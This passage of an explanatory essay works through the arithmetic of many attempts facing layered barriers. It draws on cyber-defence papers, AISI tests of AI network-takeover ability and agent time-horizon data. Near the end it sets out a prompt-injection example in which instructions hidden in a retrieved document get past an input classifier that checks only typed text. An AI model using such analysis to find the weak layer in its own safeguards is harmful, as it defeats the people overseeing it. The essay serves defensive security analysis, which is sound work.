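# Probability of catastrophe when many parallel attempts each face serial hurdles

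## Attempts, barriers and the two rules of probability that join them

Causing serious harm usually requires overcoming obstacles. A hacker who wants a company's secrets has to get into the network, find the right machine and copy the data out without anyone noticing. An AI system that set out to do damage would have to get past its developers' safeguards and then carry out the task itself. Any single attempt may be very unlikely to succeed, but with thousands of attempts the chance that at least one succeeds can be large, and most people are bad at guessing how large. The problem comes up in computer security, nuclear engineering and arguments about AI risk. The mathematics consists of two rules from elementary probability.

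If there are 10,000 attempts at some harmful outcome, and each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of four barriers, the probability that at least one attempt gets past all four is about 63%.

An *attempt* is one effort to cause the harmful outcome. It starts at the first barrier and ends when it fails or passes the last one. A *barrier* is anything an attempt must get past, whether a safeguard, such as a password check, or a difficulty of the task itself, such as writing code that has to work the first time. A *try* is one go at a single barrier. In the opening case, a failed try ends the attempt, so each attempt gets at most four tries. By contrast, a thief who enters five codes into a keypad has made five tries at one barrier within a single attempt.

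### Multiplying along the barriers

Start with the chance that one particular attempt gets through. Of the 10,000 attempts, about one in ten, or 1,000, get past the first barrier. Only those 1,000 reach the second barrier, and about 100 of them get past it. About ten get past the third, and one past the fourth. Chances multiply along a series of barriers:

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

We call this per-attempt probability q and the one-in-ten chance of passing each barrier the pass probability, p. The rule also works when barriers have different pass probabilities. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, illustrate this with two boxes of marbles, one 50% black and the other 80% black. The chance of drawing a black marble from both is 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40.

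*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same product to the security of AI systems, and adds that everyone recommends layers of defence while "nobody says what a layer is worth". If the layers fail independently, an attack's chance of success is the product of the rates at which each layer misses it. In the opening case, each layer cuts the chance of success by a factor of ten.

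### The chance of at least one success

If 10,000 attempts each have a 1-in-10,000 chance, the average number that get through is one. It is tempting to conclude that one will get through. But an average of one leaves plenty of room for none. Six dice show one six on average, and a third of the time they show no six at all. Samuel Pepys once wrote to Newton about this very throw, as McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2009) recount in *Understanding cumulative risk*. Pepys wanted to know whether at least one six from six dice was exactly as likely as at least two from twelve. (It is a little likelier: 66.5% against 61.9%.)

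The right number comes from calculating the chance that every attempt fails and subtracting it from 1. This avoids adding up the enormous number of ways to have at least one success, such as only the third attempt succeeding, or both the third and the 7,012th. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − 0.0001 = 0.9999, so the chance that all 10,000 fail is 0.9999 to the power 10,000. A pocket calculator can do this in two steps: 0.9999 to the power 100 is 0.99005, and 0.99005 to the power 100 is 0.368. So P, the chance of at least one success, is 1 − 0.368 = 0.632, or 63%.

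There is a 36.8% chance of no success, a 36.8% chance of exactly one, an 18.4% chance of two, and an 8.0% chance of three or more. The average is one because the occasions with two or more successes balance those with none.

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, combines both steps in one formula for cyberattacks with N attempts and k equal barriers: P = 1 − (1 − p^k)^N.

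### What independence means

Two events are independent when learning that one happened does not change the chance of the other. Two coin tosses are independent, but two flights leaving the same airport in a snowstorm are not, because learning that one was cancelled raises the chance that the other will be too.

The calculation of P requires the attempts to be independent. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself 10,000 times is valid only if, after 5,000 failures, the next attempt still has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success. Lohn states this assumption explicitly, and also points out that the attempts in large-scale cyberattacks have mostly not been independent. Copies of a computer worm all use the same technique, so a target that resists one copy will typically resist them all. If the 10,000 attempts in the opening case were perfect copies that succeeded or failed together, they would amount to a single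 attempt, and P would be 0.01% instead of 63%.

The role of independence between barriers is easier to miss. The second barrier's pass probability is the chance of getting past it *for an attempt that has already got past the first*. Multiplying probabilities defined this way is always correct, since it only repeats the counting of survivors. Independence matters when somebody measures each barrier separately and then multiplies the results. Suppose a lock and an alarm, tested separately, each stop nine burglars in ten. Multiplying the two pass rates gives one burglar in a hundred getting past both. But the burglars who can pick the lock may be mostly professionals, and perhaps half of them can deal with the alarm too. Then the true figure is 0.1 × 0.5, or one in twenty.

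### What counts as a catastrophe

In this calculation, catastrophe means an outcome that needs only one success, so P is the probability of at least one. If catastrophe required at least two successes, its probability in the opening case would be 26%, and if it required at least three, 8%. One success is not always enough. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, mentions an intruder who wants to stay inside a network but whom the defenders keep discovering and expelling. Such an intruder may have to succeed many times. Whether one success would be enough for an AI catastrophe is an empirical question that the rules of probability can't settle.

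Events after the first success do not affect P. A real catastrophe might well end all further attempts, but that does not lower its probability. This is easy to get wrong, as an example from McCloy and colleagues shows. They discuss three shots of Russian roulette with bullets in two of the six chambers, so that each shot is fatal one time in three. Because death ends the game, they count only 15 ways it can go, 7 of them fatal, and put the chance of death at 7/15, or 47%. But the 15 are not equally likely. If the player spins the cylinder before every shot, death comes on the first shot with probability 1/3, on the second with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and on the third with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27. These add up to 19/27, or 70%. The chance of at least one harmful outcome in three is the same when nothing stops the series early.

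### Why the answer surprises people

Psychologists have studied both parts of the calculation. They call an event *conjunctive* if it requires several things all to happen, and *disjunctive* if any one of several things is enough. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between gambles, one on a single event and the other on an event made up of several. The choices suggested that people overestimate the probability of conjunctive events and underestimate that of disjunctive ones.

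*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes three bets on drawing red marbles from a bag. The simple bet was to draw red once from a bag that was half red, which has a probability of 0.50. The conjunctive bet was to draw red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, and the disjunctive bet was to draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. In both of these, the marble was put back after each draw. Most people preferred the conjunctive bet to the simple one, and the simple bet to the disjunctive one. Both times they preferred the bet they were less likely to win, since the conjunctive bet has a probability of 0.9^7, or 0.48, and the disjunctive bet has a probability of 1 − 0.9^7, or 0.52.

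Tversky and Kahneman explain both errors by anchoring. People start from the stated probability of a single event and don't adjust far enough. They therefore overestimate the probability of a chain, which is lower than that of the single event, and underestimate the probability of "at least one", which is higher. This makes people too optimistic about plans, which need every step to succeed, and not worried enough about the failure of complex systems such as reactors, which any essential part can cause.

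The opening case contains both structures, one inside the other, and the two errors push in opposite directions. Someone who anchors on one in ten might guess that an attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing all four barriers, then apply the second rule correctly and get a P of 99.995%. Someone else might get the 1 in 10,000 right, anchor on that figure, and dismiss the overall danger as negligible. The research therefore gives good reason to distrust an intuitive answer to the full question, but it doesn't show whether it will be too high or too low.

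The error about chains persists even with more experience. Nilsson and colleagues had 29 students in Basel learn the contents of five boxes of marbles by watching samples, and then estimate the chance of particular pairs of draws. The estimates were too high by 0.18 on average, and still too high by 0.17 after a second round of sampling. Most students seemed to take a weighted average of the two probabilities instead of multiplying them. This would be a serious mistake in judging safeguards, because the average of one-tenth and one-tenth is one-tenth, so a second barrier as good as the first would appear to add nothing. In a second experiment, memory aids that reminded people of the separate probabilities reduced the overestimation.

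The evidence on "at least one" events is less consistent. McCloy and colleagues review experiments by Doyle (1997) in which people estimated the chance that a natural hazard would hit a house at least once over some number of years. The most common method was to multiply the yearly chance by the number of years, which gives too high an answer, and some participants gave probabilities above 1. In the opening case the same method gives 100%, and with twice as many attempts it would give 200%. Researchers still generally report that people underestimate on average. According to *Narrative visualizations* (2025), that average may combine one group who underestimate severely with another who overestimate slightly.

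Listing the separate routes to a bad outcome can lower people's estimates of its probability. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024), people who know the total risk of an infection from a flea bite, say 58%, judge it less likely after also hearing that 10% of people catch it from one kind of flea, 8% from another, and so on. A small group who gave extremely low answers accounts for much of the effect.

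Counting survivors does seem to help people judge risks that come in stages. McCloy and colleagues asked 37 people in Dublin about three-stage risks, one stage at a time. Some of them were asked how many of the people who had escaped harm so far would escape again. This group averaged 22.0 correct answers out of 24, against 15.4 for the others. Whether the problem used percentages or numbers of people made no reliable difference.

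### Two slogans, one calculation

People who argue about security tend to use one of two slogans, either that the attacker needs to succeed only once or that the defender needs to stop an attack at only one stage. Bejtlich (2009) presents a version of each in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, where the intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise an enterprise, and the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to start responding.

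The second slogan draws heavily on *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, who worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin. They divide an intrusion into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the final action on the target, and call the sequence a kill chain. The intruder has to complete every stage, so "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this idea to AI safety, where an accident normally happens only if all the protections fail at once.

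Each slogan is true, and each describes half of the same calculation. In the opening case the halves look like this:

| | Within one attempt | Across all 10,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | must pass all four barriers: 0.01% | needs one success: 63.2% |
| Defender | needs one barrier to hold: 99.99% | must stop every attempt: 36.8% |

Each column adds up to 100%, because in each column one side's success is the other side's failure. The attacker must get past every barrier within an attempt, but needs only at least one attempt to succeed. The defender needs at least one barrier to hold in every attempt. Lohn lists the two slogans among the standard arguments for defensive and offensive advantage in cyberspace and joins them similarly, saying that an attacker must beat the full set of defences in a campaign but often needs only one campaign to work.

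Neither slogan can show who has the advantage, because neither contains any numbers. Hutchins and colleagues conclude from their model that persistent intruders "have no inherent advantage over defenders". They have other reasons, chiefly that defenders can learn from repeated intrusions, but the fact that one barrier is enough to stop an attack does not establish this conclusion. The defender in the opening case stops 99.99% of attempts and is still more likely than not to suffer the catastrophe. The attacker's slogan does not establish an advantage either. With ten attempts instead of 10,000, the attacker still needs to succeed only once, but the chance of that is 0.1%.

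## The formula for equal, independent barriers and what changes its result most

To get beyond the slogans, put numbers into the formula that joins them. For k equal, independent barriers, where q = p^k, it is

P = 1 − (1 − p^k)^N

Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, derived it six years before applying it to AI.

### Expected successes

The exact formula is awkward by hand, because it raises a number very close to 1 to a very large power. There is a good shortcut. When q is small, 1 − q is almost equal to e^(−q), where e is the constant 2.718. At q = 0.0001 the two differ by five parts in a billion. Multiplying N copies of e^(−q) together gives e^(−Nq), so

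P ≈ 1 − e^(−Nq)

For 10,000 attempts that each face four barriers, with a one-in-ten chance of passing each barrier, the shortcut gives 63.212% and the exact formula gives 63.214%. The shortcut is always too low, but the error is large only when a single attempt has a good chance of succeeding. For two attempts that each have a 50% chance of success, the shortcut gives 63%, while the correct answer is 75%.

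The product Nq is the expected number of successes, and nothing else appears in the shortcut. A billion attempts at one in a billion are therefore as dangerous as 10,000 attempts at one in 10,000. With p = 0.1 and k = 4, P grows like this:

| Attempts (N) | Expected successes (Nq) | P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

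While the expected number of successes is well below one, P nearly equals it, so ten times as many attempts makes catastrophe about ten times as likely. Multiplying the chance per attempt by the number of attempts works well in this range, although it misled people in Doyle's experiments on natural hazards. The method becomes inaccurate around one expected success. P has little room to rise from there, so increasing the attempts from 10,000 to 100,000 only raises it from 63% to near certainty.

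P reaches one half when e^(−Nq) = 1/2, which means Nq = 0.69, or N = 0.69/q. If q is 1 in 10,000, P is 1% after 100 attempts, 50% after about 6,900, and 99% after about 46,000. N therefore has to grow about 460-fold to raise P from 1% to 99%. Estimates of N and q for a real danger can easily be off by more than that. Someone who knows the expected number of successes, Nq, only to within a factor of a thousand may be unable to say whether catastrophe is very unlikely or nearly certain.

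### Comparing N, p and k

P depends on N, p and k through the product N × p^k. Doubling N doubles this product, while doubling p at every barrier multiplies it by 2^k, because each of the k barriers contributes a factor of two.

If 1,000 attempts each face four barriers and have a p = 0.1 chance of passing each one, the probability of at least one success, P, is 9.5%. Doubling the number of attempts to 2,000 raises expected successes from 0.1 to 0.2 and P to 18%. Doubling p to 0.2 instead raises expected successes to 1.6 and P to about 80%. With p still at 0.1, an attacker would need 16,000 attempts to reach the same P.

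Small increases in p also compound across barriers. If p rises by a tenth at every barrier, from 0.10 to 0.11, expected successes rise by 46% with four barriers and almost sevenfold with twenty. Matching the effect of a tenfold increase in attempts requires raising each p by 78% with four barriers, but only 26% with ten. Adding barriers therefore strengthens a defence but also makes it more sensitive to anything that weakens all of them.

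Raising p has this large an effect only if p rises at every barrier. An attacker who learns a trick that doubles the chance of passing one barrier only doubles q, which has about the same effect as doubling N.

An extra barrier multiplies expected successes by its pass probability, p. A barrier with p = 0.1 offsets a tenfold rise in the number of attempts, N, one with p = 0.5 offsets a doubling, and one with p = 0.9 offsets an 11% rise. Removing a barrier has the reverse effect, so switching off a safeguard that stops nine in ten attempts increases expected successes as much as making ten times as many attempts would.

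Lohn's 2019 paper contrasts two kinds of organisation. Companies with valuable data may face many low-skilled attackers (high N, low p), while armed forces and operators of critical infrastructure may face a few highly skilled ones (low N, high p). If both kinds have six barriers, the formula gives one expected success and a P of 63% for a million attempts with p = 0.1. For ten attempts with p = 0.7, it gives a P of 71%, so the second organisation is in more danger despite facing 100,000 times fewer attempts.

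### How many barriers are enough

A defender may want to turn the question round, fix an acceptable P and ask how many barriers it takes. Call the target L. When L is small, P is nearly Nq, so the condition is N × p^k = L. Dividing by N and taking logarithms gives

k = log(N/L) / log(1/p)

rounded up to a whole number. For L = 1%, a million attempts make N/L equal to 100 million, which has a base-10 logarithm of 8. If p = 0.1, then log(1/p) is 1 and the answer is eight barriers. The table gives the answers for weaker barriers and for a billion attempts.

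| Pass probability (p) | Barriers for a million attempts | Barriers for a billion attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 37 |
| 0.9 | 175 | 241 |

Reading across, a thousandfold increase in attempts raises the number of barriers needed from eight to 11, or from 27 to 37. Reading down, the numbers grow much faster, and at p = 0.99 a million attempts would require 1,833 barriers. Lohn's 2019 paper reports that each further increase in the number of attackers requires fewer additional defences than the last, whereas each further weakening of the defences requires more. This is because, in the formula for k, N appears inside a logarithm, which grows slowly, while p appears in the denominator, which approaches zero as p approaches 1.

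The target risk L is in the same logarithm as the number of attempts N, so cutting L from 1% to 0.1% requires as many extra barriers as a tenfold increase in N.

### The case for barriers and the case for numbers

Lohn applies this arithmetic to a future in which AI systems launch many original cyberattacks, unlike the identical copies of a worm. In the model, each defence either holds or fails, and p is the chance that it fails or is irrelevant to the attack. Rearranging the formula gives N ≈ L/p^k, the number of attempts that a set of defences can face at a fixed risk. Each added defence multiplies that number by 1/p.

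Lohn starts with five attackers and ten defences, and holds the chance of a breach at one in a thousand. Each defence can then fail 43% of the time. To keep the same risk against five million attackers, the defender needs 27 such defences, by the formula for k. Alternatively, the defender can keep ten and improve each one until it fails about 11% of the time. Lohn concludes that small additions to the number or quality of defences can offset exponential growth in independent attacks. Lohn also notes that weakening the defences has the same effect as an exponential increase in attacks.

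Many people in security expect attackers to win because they can make so many attempts. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes attackers' historical advantage as structural, since defenders must secure vast attack surfaces and attackers need only one success. It warns that new AI capabilities may widen that advantage. In the formula, a large attack surface raises N, because an attacker can make attempts on every exposed machine and account.

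Lohn has since sounded a warning of this kind. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), a notice from the Georgetown University centre where Lohn works, summarises an op-ed in which Lohn sees core defences, including defence in depth, breaking down against adaptive, large-scale attackers. Yet the version of the paper that Lohn dated May 2026 keeps the original conclusion. The two positions may be less far apart than they look, because adaptive attackers learn from their failures and the formula for equal, independent barriers describes attackers who don't. (The paper has a separate model for attackers who learn.)

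Both views are mathematically correct. P approaches 100% as N grows with the barriers fixed, for any p above zero, and approaches zero as barriers are added with N fixed, for any p below one. The dispute is about which will grow, N or the number of barriers, and how fast. If attempts multiply by ten every year, a defender can keep P roughly steady by adding one barrier a year with p = 0.1, or ten barriers every three years with p = 0.5.

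The two can also grow together. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) reports an analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), which found that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment tends to help attackers if overall investment is low and defenders if it is high. They reason that an attacker can use any software flaw the defender has not yet found and fixed, but software that doesn't change has only finitely many flaws.

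A toy version of the formula has much the same shape. Suppose barriers are weak, with p = 0.9, and each new barrier comes with one new attempt. P is 90% with one of each, rises to 98.6% with ten of each, then falls to 23% with fifty and 0.3% with a hundred. The extra attempts matter more at first, but the extra barriers eventually outweigh them because each new barrier multiplies every attempt's chance of success by 0.9, while each new attempt adds at most its own chance of success to P. The length of the early period depends on p, and a defender may not survive it.

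### What attempts and barriers cost

If each attempt cost a dollar, going from a million attempts to a billion would cost an attacker $999 million. To offset that increase, the defender would need three more barriers with p = 0.1. The attacker would therefore spend more than the defender unless barriers were extraordinarily expensive. A large number of attempts is a serious threat only where each one costs almost nothing.

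AI could make attempts cheap, although the price of running the best models matters. CNAS lists the growing cost of inference, the computation a model uses each time it runs, among the developments that may favour attackers. For some dangers, however, ordinary use supplies the attempts without anyone setting out to buy them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) studies how the risk of harmful model outputs grows with the scale of deployment, which can reach billions of queries. Generating that many queries in advance as a test would be prohibitively expensive for the developer.

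The cost of barriers is harder to estimate. Lohn's 2019 paper models the price of one defence simply, as A/(p − p_best), where A is a constant, p is the defence's failure rate, and p_best is the failure rate of the best defence available. Stronger defences cost more, and no perfect defence can be bought. Lohn finds the best mix graphically, and in the paper's example it is a modest number of medium-strength defences.

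Setting p_best to zero makes it possible to solve the model by hand. Each barrier then costs A/p, and the defender needs ln(N/L)/ln(1/p) of them, where ln is the logarithm to base e. The total cost is

A × ln(N/L) / (p × ln(1/p))

The total cost is lowest when p × ln(1/p) is highest, which happens at p = 1/e, or about 0.37, whatever N is. At that minimum, each barrier lets through more than a third of the attempts that reach it. If fractional barriers are allowed, keeping the total risk from a million attempts to 1% takes 18.4 barriers and costs 50A. For a billion attempts, it takes 25.3 barriers and costs 69A, which is less than 40% more for a thousand times as many attempts.

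That result is very favourable to defenders, but it depends heavily on assuming that each new barrier fails independently of those already in place and that the twentieth barrier is no more burdensome than the first. Lohn's 2025 paper gives reasons to doubt the second assumption. Defences slow down digital processes and annoy users, so having many of them may make it hard to get any work done.

These burdens fall on legitimate users, who usually far outnumber attackers. A check that delays each use of a system by one second adds 32 years of waiting per billion uses, even if nobody ever attacks. Twenty such checks add more than 600 years. A company that could easily afford twenty barriers may refuse to add a fifth because customers would leave. The number of barriers, k, is then fixed in practice while the number of attempts, N, can keep growing, so the pessimists are right about that company.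 Lohn's conclusion is much more plausible for a nuclear weapons store, because its few legitimate visitors can put up with a great deal of inconvenience.

Difficulties of the task itself also count towards k, and these cost the defender nothing. But the defender usually can't add more of them.

### When every barrier gets weaker at once

So far p has been fixed while N and k changed. A general rise in attacker skill increases p at every barrier, and the formula is most sensitive to this change. Lohn's 2025 paper allows for such a rise, noting that AI might invent better attack tactics than humans have.

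A defender who followed the cost model would buy 19 barriers with p = 0.37, giving a P of 0.6% against a million attempts. If attackers improve until they pass each barrier half the time, P rises to 85%. Eight barriers with p = 0.1 would cost over 50% more (80A against 51A), but the same relative improvement would raise their p to 0.135 and P from 1% to only about 11%. If improvement multiplies p by the same factor for both kinds of barrier, as assumed here, the cheapest set is more vulnerable to it than the more expensive one.

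AI systems have improved quickly at attacks with a fixed number of steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI had earlier reported 3 completions in 10 for the first version, and no earlier model had finished. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a 30% chance of finishing would mean a pass probability of 96.3% per step, and a 60% chance would mean 98.4%, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step would double q.

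That calculation is rough. If every step were equally hard, the first version would have averaged about 18 steps, but AISI measured 22, so the later steps were probably harder. The difference between three successes in ten and six in ten could also be partly luck. But the newer version also completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, a second simulated attack that no model had completed before. The networks had no active defenders, so the results reflect the difficulty of the task more than the strength of safeguards.

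Sources disagree enormously about how much a general rise in skill helps when q is very small. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) examined data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by the time a skilled human would need. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each human-minute of work, as if a task were a long series of small barriers with equal p. Doubling the length of the task then squares the chance of success. Halving the failure rate doubles the length of task an agent can manage, and the chance of completing a task of fixed length without failure becomes the square root of what it was.

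Under Ord's rule, doubling an agent's time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) replaces its chance of success with the square root of that chance, so 1 in 10,000 would become 1 in 100. With four barriers, p would rise from 0.1 to 0.32 at each, and P for 1,000 attempts would rise from 9.5% to 99.996%. Bringing P back to 9.5% would take eight of these weaker barriers, and sixteen after another doubling. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put METR's latest doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would increase the time horizon tenfold in a year. Keeping P at 9.5% would then take forty barriers instead of four.

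The rule may not hold so far from the data. METR fits a different curve, on which success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, completed 59-minute tasks half the time and 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. With a constant failure rate, it would have achieved 80% success on 19-minute tasks. On a METR-type curve that matches the observed ratio of about one to four, doubling the time horizon doubles a small chance of success. A year of progress would then raise q tenfold, and one extra barrier with p = 0.1 would cancel that increase if its p stayed the same. Ord judges that both curves fit the original data about equally well. But a suite of 170 tasks is far too small to show what happens at success rates of one in 10,000, where the curves differ most.

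Ord now thinks that agents' failure rates probably decline as a task goes on, rather than staying constant. Zhao (2026) quotes this view in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* but argues that the curves can't establish it, because they average over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate, high for some and low for others. Nearly all successes on long tasks then come from those with low rates, so the average success rate falls off slowly even though no single task's failure rate declines. The square-root rule could therefore still hold for one particular attack.

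Zhao proposes separating the two explanations by running each task repeatedly and checking how often two runs both succeed, a method that works under certain assumptions. In one release of METR's data, the results for five leading models count against a constant or falling failure rate. In another release, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. If failure rates rise within a task, greater skill would help even more than Ord's rule implies. Zhao leaves open the possibility that human time is only a loose measure of difficulty, and says that settling the question requires experiments on the same task at several lengths.

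Defenders can also use AI to improve monitoring and speed up repair, which lowers every p. Halving p at each of four barriers cuts expected successes sixteenfold. The net effect of AI depends on which side improves sooner at those barriers. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models in cyber skill by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 evaluations. Defenders with early access to the best models therefore have roughly four to seven months to strengthen their barriers before the same skill becomes available to everyone. They could have longer for the latest advances, since AISI does not assume that open-weight models will match the recent jumps.

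## Barriers of different strength

Real barriers differ in strength. A bored receptionist may stop few intruders, while the vault behind the reception desk stops nearly all of them. To allow for this, replace p^k in the formula for P by the product of the separate pass probabilities:

q = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each pass probability is still the chance for an attempt that has got past the earlier barriers.

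Suppose four barriers have pass probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.08 and 0.30. They average 0.1, but their product is 0.0000024, so an attempt gets through 2.4 times in a million. Four equal barriers with p = 0.1 let through 100 in a million. With 10,000 attempts, the probability of catastrophe is 2.4% for the unequal set and 63% for the equal set.

### Why equal barriers are the worst case

For a given average pass probability, q is highest when all the barriers are equally strong. This is because the average of k non-negative numbers is at least the k-th root of their product, and the two are equal only when all the numbers are the same (the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means). So q can never exceed the average pass probability raised to the power k.

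If two barriers have pass probabilities m + s and m − s, their average is m and their product is m² − s². For a given average, any gap between the two probabilities therefore makes the product smaller.

With more barriers, the same argument applies to two at a time. Replacing the largest and smallest of the four numbers above, 0.30 and 0.01, with 0.21 and 0.10 keeps their sum at 0.31 but brings them closer together, and the product of all four rises from 2.4 to 16.8 in a million. Replacing 0.21 and 0.01 with 0.12 and 0.10 then raises the product to 96 in a million, and replacing 0.12 and 0.08 with 0.10 and 0.10 raises it to 100 in a million. Any unequal set can be made equal in this way, and every step raises q.

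Lohn's 2025 paper relies on this result to justify using a single p for all defences, calling it the conservative assumption. Its extreme example is a pair of defences, one that always fails and one that never does. Their average p is 0.5, which would suggest that a quarter of attacks succeed, yet none do. (Unequal barriers also help the defender against an attacker who keeps the progress already made, though the formula is different.)

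The assumption is conservative only if the average is right. Suppose a tester measures the first three barriers in the example, finds an average of 0.033, and assumes that the fourth is about as good. The estimate of q is then 1.2 in a million, half the true figure. If the fourth barrier were useless, the true figure would be 8 in a million, more than six times the estimate. The average must also cover the barriers that a single attempt faces, because differences in skill between attempts can make the estimate too low.

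### Adding a weak barrier

An extra barrier multiplies q by its own pass probability p, so even a very weak one can't increase the danger if the others stay as they were. But a barrier with p = 0.99 removes only 1% of expected successes, and one with p = 1 removes none.

A barrier may also be strong against one kind of attack and nearly useless against another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* illustrates this with assumed figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the material that an AI system reads. When the attacker types the instructions directly, the model refuses 60% of them, a classifier on the input catches 70% of the rest, and a filter on the output catches half of what remains, so 6% get through. An attacker can instead hide the instructions in a document that the system later retrieves. The model alone lets through 80% of these attacks,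 and adding the input classifier reduces that only to 76%, because the classifier doesn't check the document. The classifier's p is therefore 0.3 against typed instructions and 0.95 against hidden ones. Together, the classifier and the output filter wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

The condition that the other barriers stay as they were is important. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could increase the risk. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons: common-mode error, where one fault defeats several safeguards; social shirking, where guards leave the work to one another; and overcompensation, where people who feel safer take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a generic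 security system, and the results supported two of the three.

A small weakening of the existing barriers can cancel the benefit of a new one. Suppose a defender with four barriers at p = 0.10 adds a fifth at p = 0.5, which halves q. If people then relax and p rises to 0.12 for each of the original four, q ends up 4% higher than it was before the addition. Weak additions are the most likely to do harm, because even less slackening cancels their benefit. If the fifth barrier has p = 0.9, a rise from 0.100 to 0.103 in the other four is enough.

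Bunn, an expert on nuclear security, accepted much of Sagan's argument. Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* cites some evidence, partly from interviews with guards, of harmful side effects at American plants after regulators ordered tighter security. But Bunn thinks such arguments prove only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. The arithmetic partly supports this view, because if the new barrier is strong, the old ones have to get a lot worse before adding it leaves the defender worse off. With a fifth barrier at p = 0.1, each of the other four would have to rise from 0.10 to about 0.18.

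### Where to strengthen

Halving any one barrier's pass probability halves q. In the example with four unequal barriers, q falls to 1.2 in a million whether the weakest barrier's pass probability is cut from 0.30 to 0.15 or one of the strongest's is cut from 0.01 to 0.005. A defender who can halve any of them should choose the one that takes the fewest resources.

Cutting p by a fixed number of percentage points, by contrast, helps most at the barrier that is already strongest. If 10,000 attempts face two barriers with pass probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, then on average 5,000 get past the weak barrier and 50 of those get past the strong one. Lowering the strong barrier's p by half a percentage point, to 0.005, reduces the 50 to 25. Lowering the weak barrier's p by the same amount, to 0.495, reduces it only to 49.5, because the strong barrier would have stopped nearly all of the 50 extra attempts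 that the weak one now stops.

Engineers have a name for this sensitivity, Birnbaum's measure: the rate at which the reliability of a whole system changes as the reliability of one component changes. As Rausand, in *Component Importance*, explains, it also equals the probability that the component is critical, meaning that the system works if that component works and fails if it doesn't. A barrier is critical when every other barrier has failed. Here that is true of the strong barrier half the time and of the weak one 1% of the time, so a percentage point at the strong barrier is worth fifty times as much. Vatn (2021), in *TPK4120*, gives the same advice for systems that survive as long as one component works: improve the best one. (Both call this a parallel structure, which can confuse readers who picture an attacker meeting the barriers one after another.)

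But the same reduction in p is harder to achieve for some barriers than for others. Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.005 means eliminating half of the barrier's failures. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.495 means eliminating one failure in a hundred, which is presumably far easier.

The advice reverses under the simplified cost model in Lohn's 2019 paper, where a barrier costs A/p. The barrier with p = 0.5 costs 2A and the one with p = 0.01 costs 100A. Spending another A on the weak barrier lowers its p to 0.33 and cuts q by a third, while spending the same amount on the strong one lowers its p to 0.0099 and cuts q by 1%.

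In this cost model, equal barriers are also the cheapest way to reach a given q. The set with pass probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.08 and 0.30 costs 216A, while four equal barriers with p = 0.039 have the same product and cost 102A. If Lohn's prices are roughly right, a defender with a fixed budget therefore gets the lowest q from equal barriers. This is consistent with the result that equal barriers are the worst case, because that result compares sets with the same *average* p, and a defender doesn't pay for barriers by their average.

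Some barriers are cheaper for their strength than a smooth price curve would predict. Lohn suggests buying these first and applying the cost model only to the remaining risk. One cheap barrier with p = 0.01 reduces risk as much as two with p = 0.1.

Another argument for strengthening the strong barrier applies when the attacker can choose the order of attack. *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems* (Azaiez and Bier, 2004) models a defender whose spending makes attacks more expensive without changing their chance of success. Suppose an attack on either of the two barriers costs $100. A sensible attacker starts with the strong one, to find out early if the plan is hopeless. The expected cost is $100 plus a 1% chance of spending another $100 on the weak one, or $101. Starting with the weak barrier would cost $150 on average.

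If the defender makes the attack on the strong barrier $50 more expensive, the attacker's expected cost rises from $101 to $151. The same increase at the weak barrier raises it only to $101.50, because the attacker rarely gets that far. Azaiez and Bier conclude that when attack costs start out equal, the defender should spend the money on the most robust component until the next one becomes an equally attractive place to start. This leaves q unchanged but protects the defender by pricing out some attackers, which lowers N. Azaiez and Bier note that the model suits computer attacks less well, because these may cost the attacker almost nothing.

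### Alternative routes

So far every attempt has faced the same barriers. Often there are several routes to the same harm, each with barriers of its own. A burglar can use the front door or the skylight. Expected successes add across routes:

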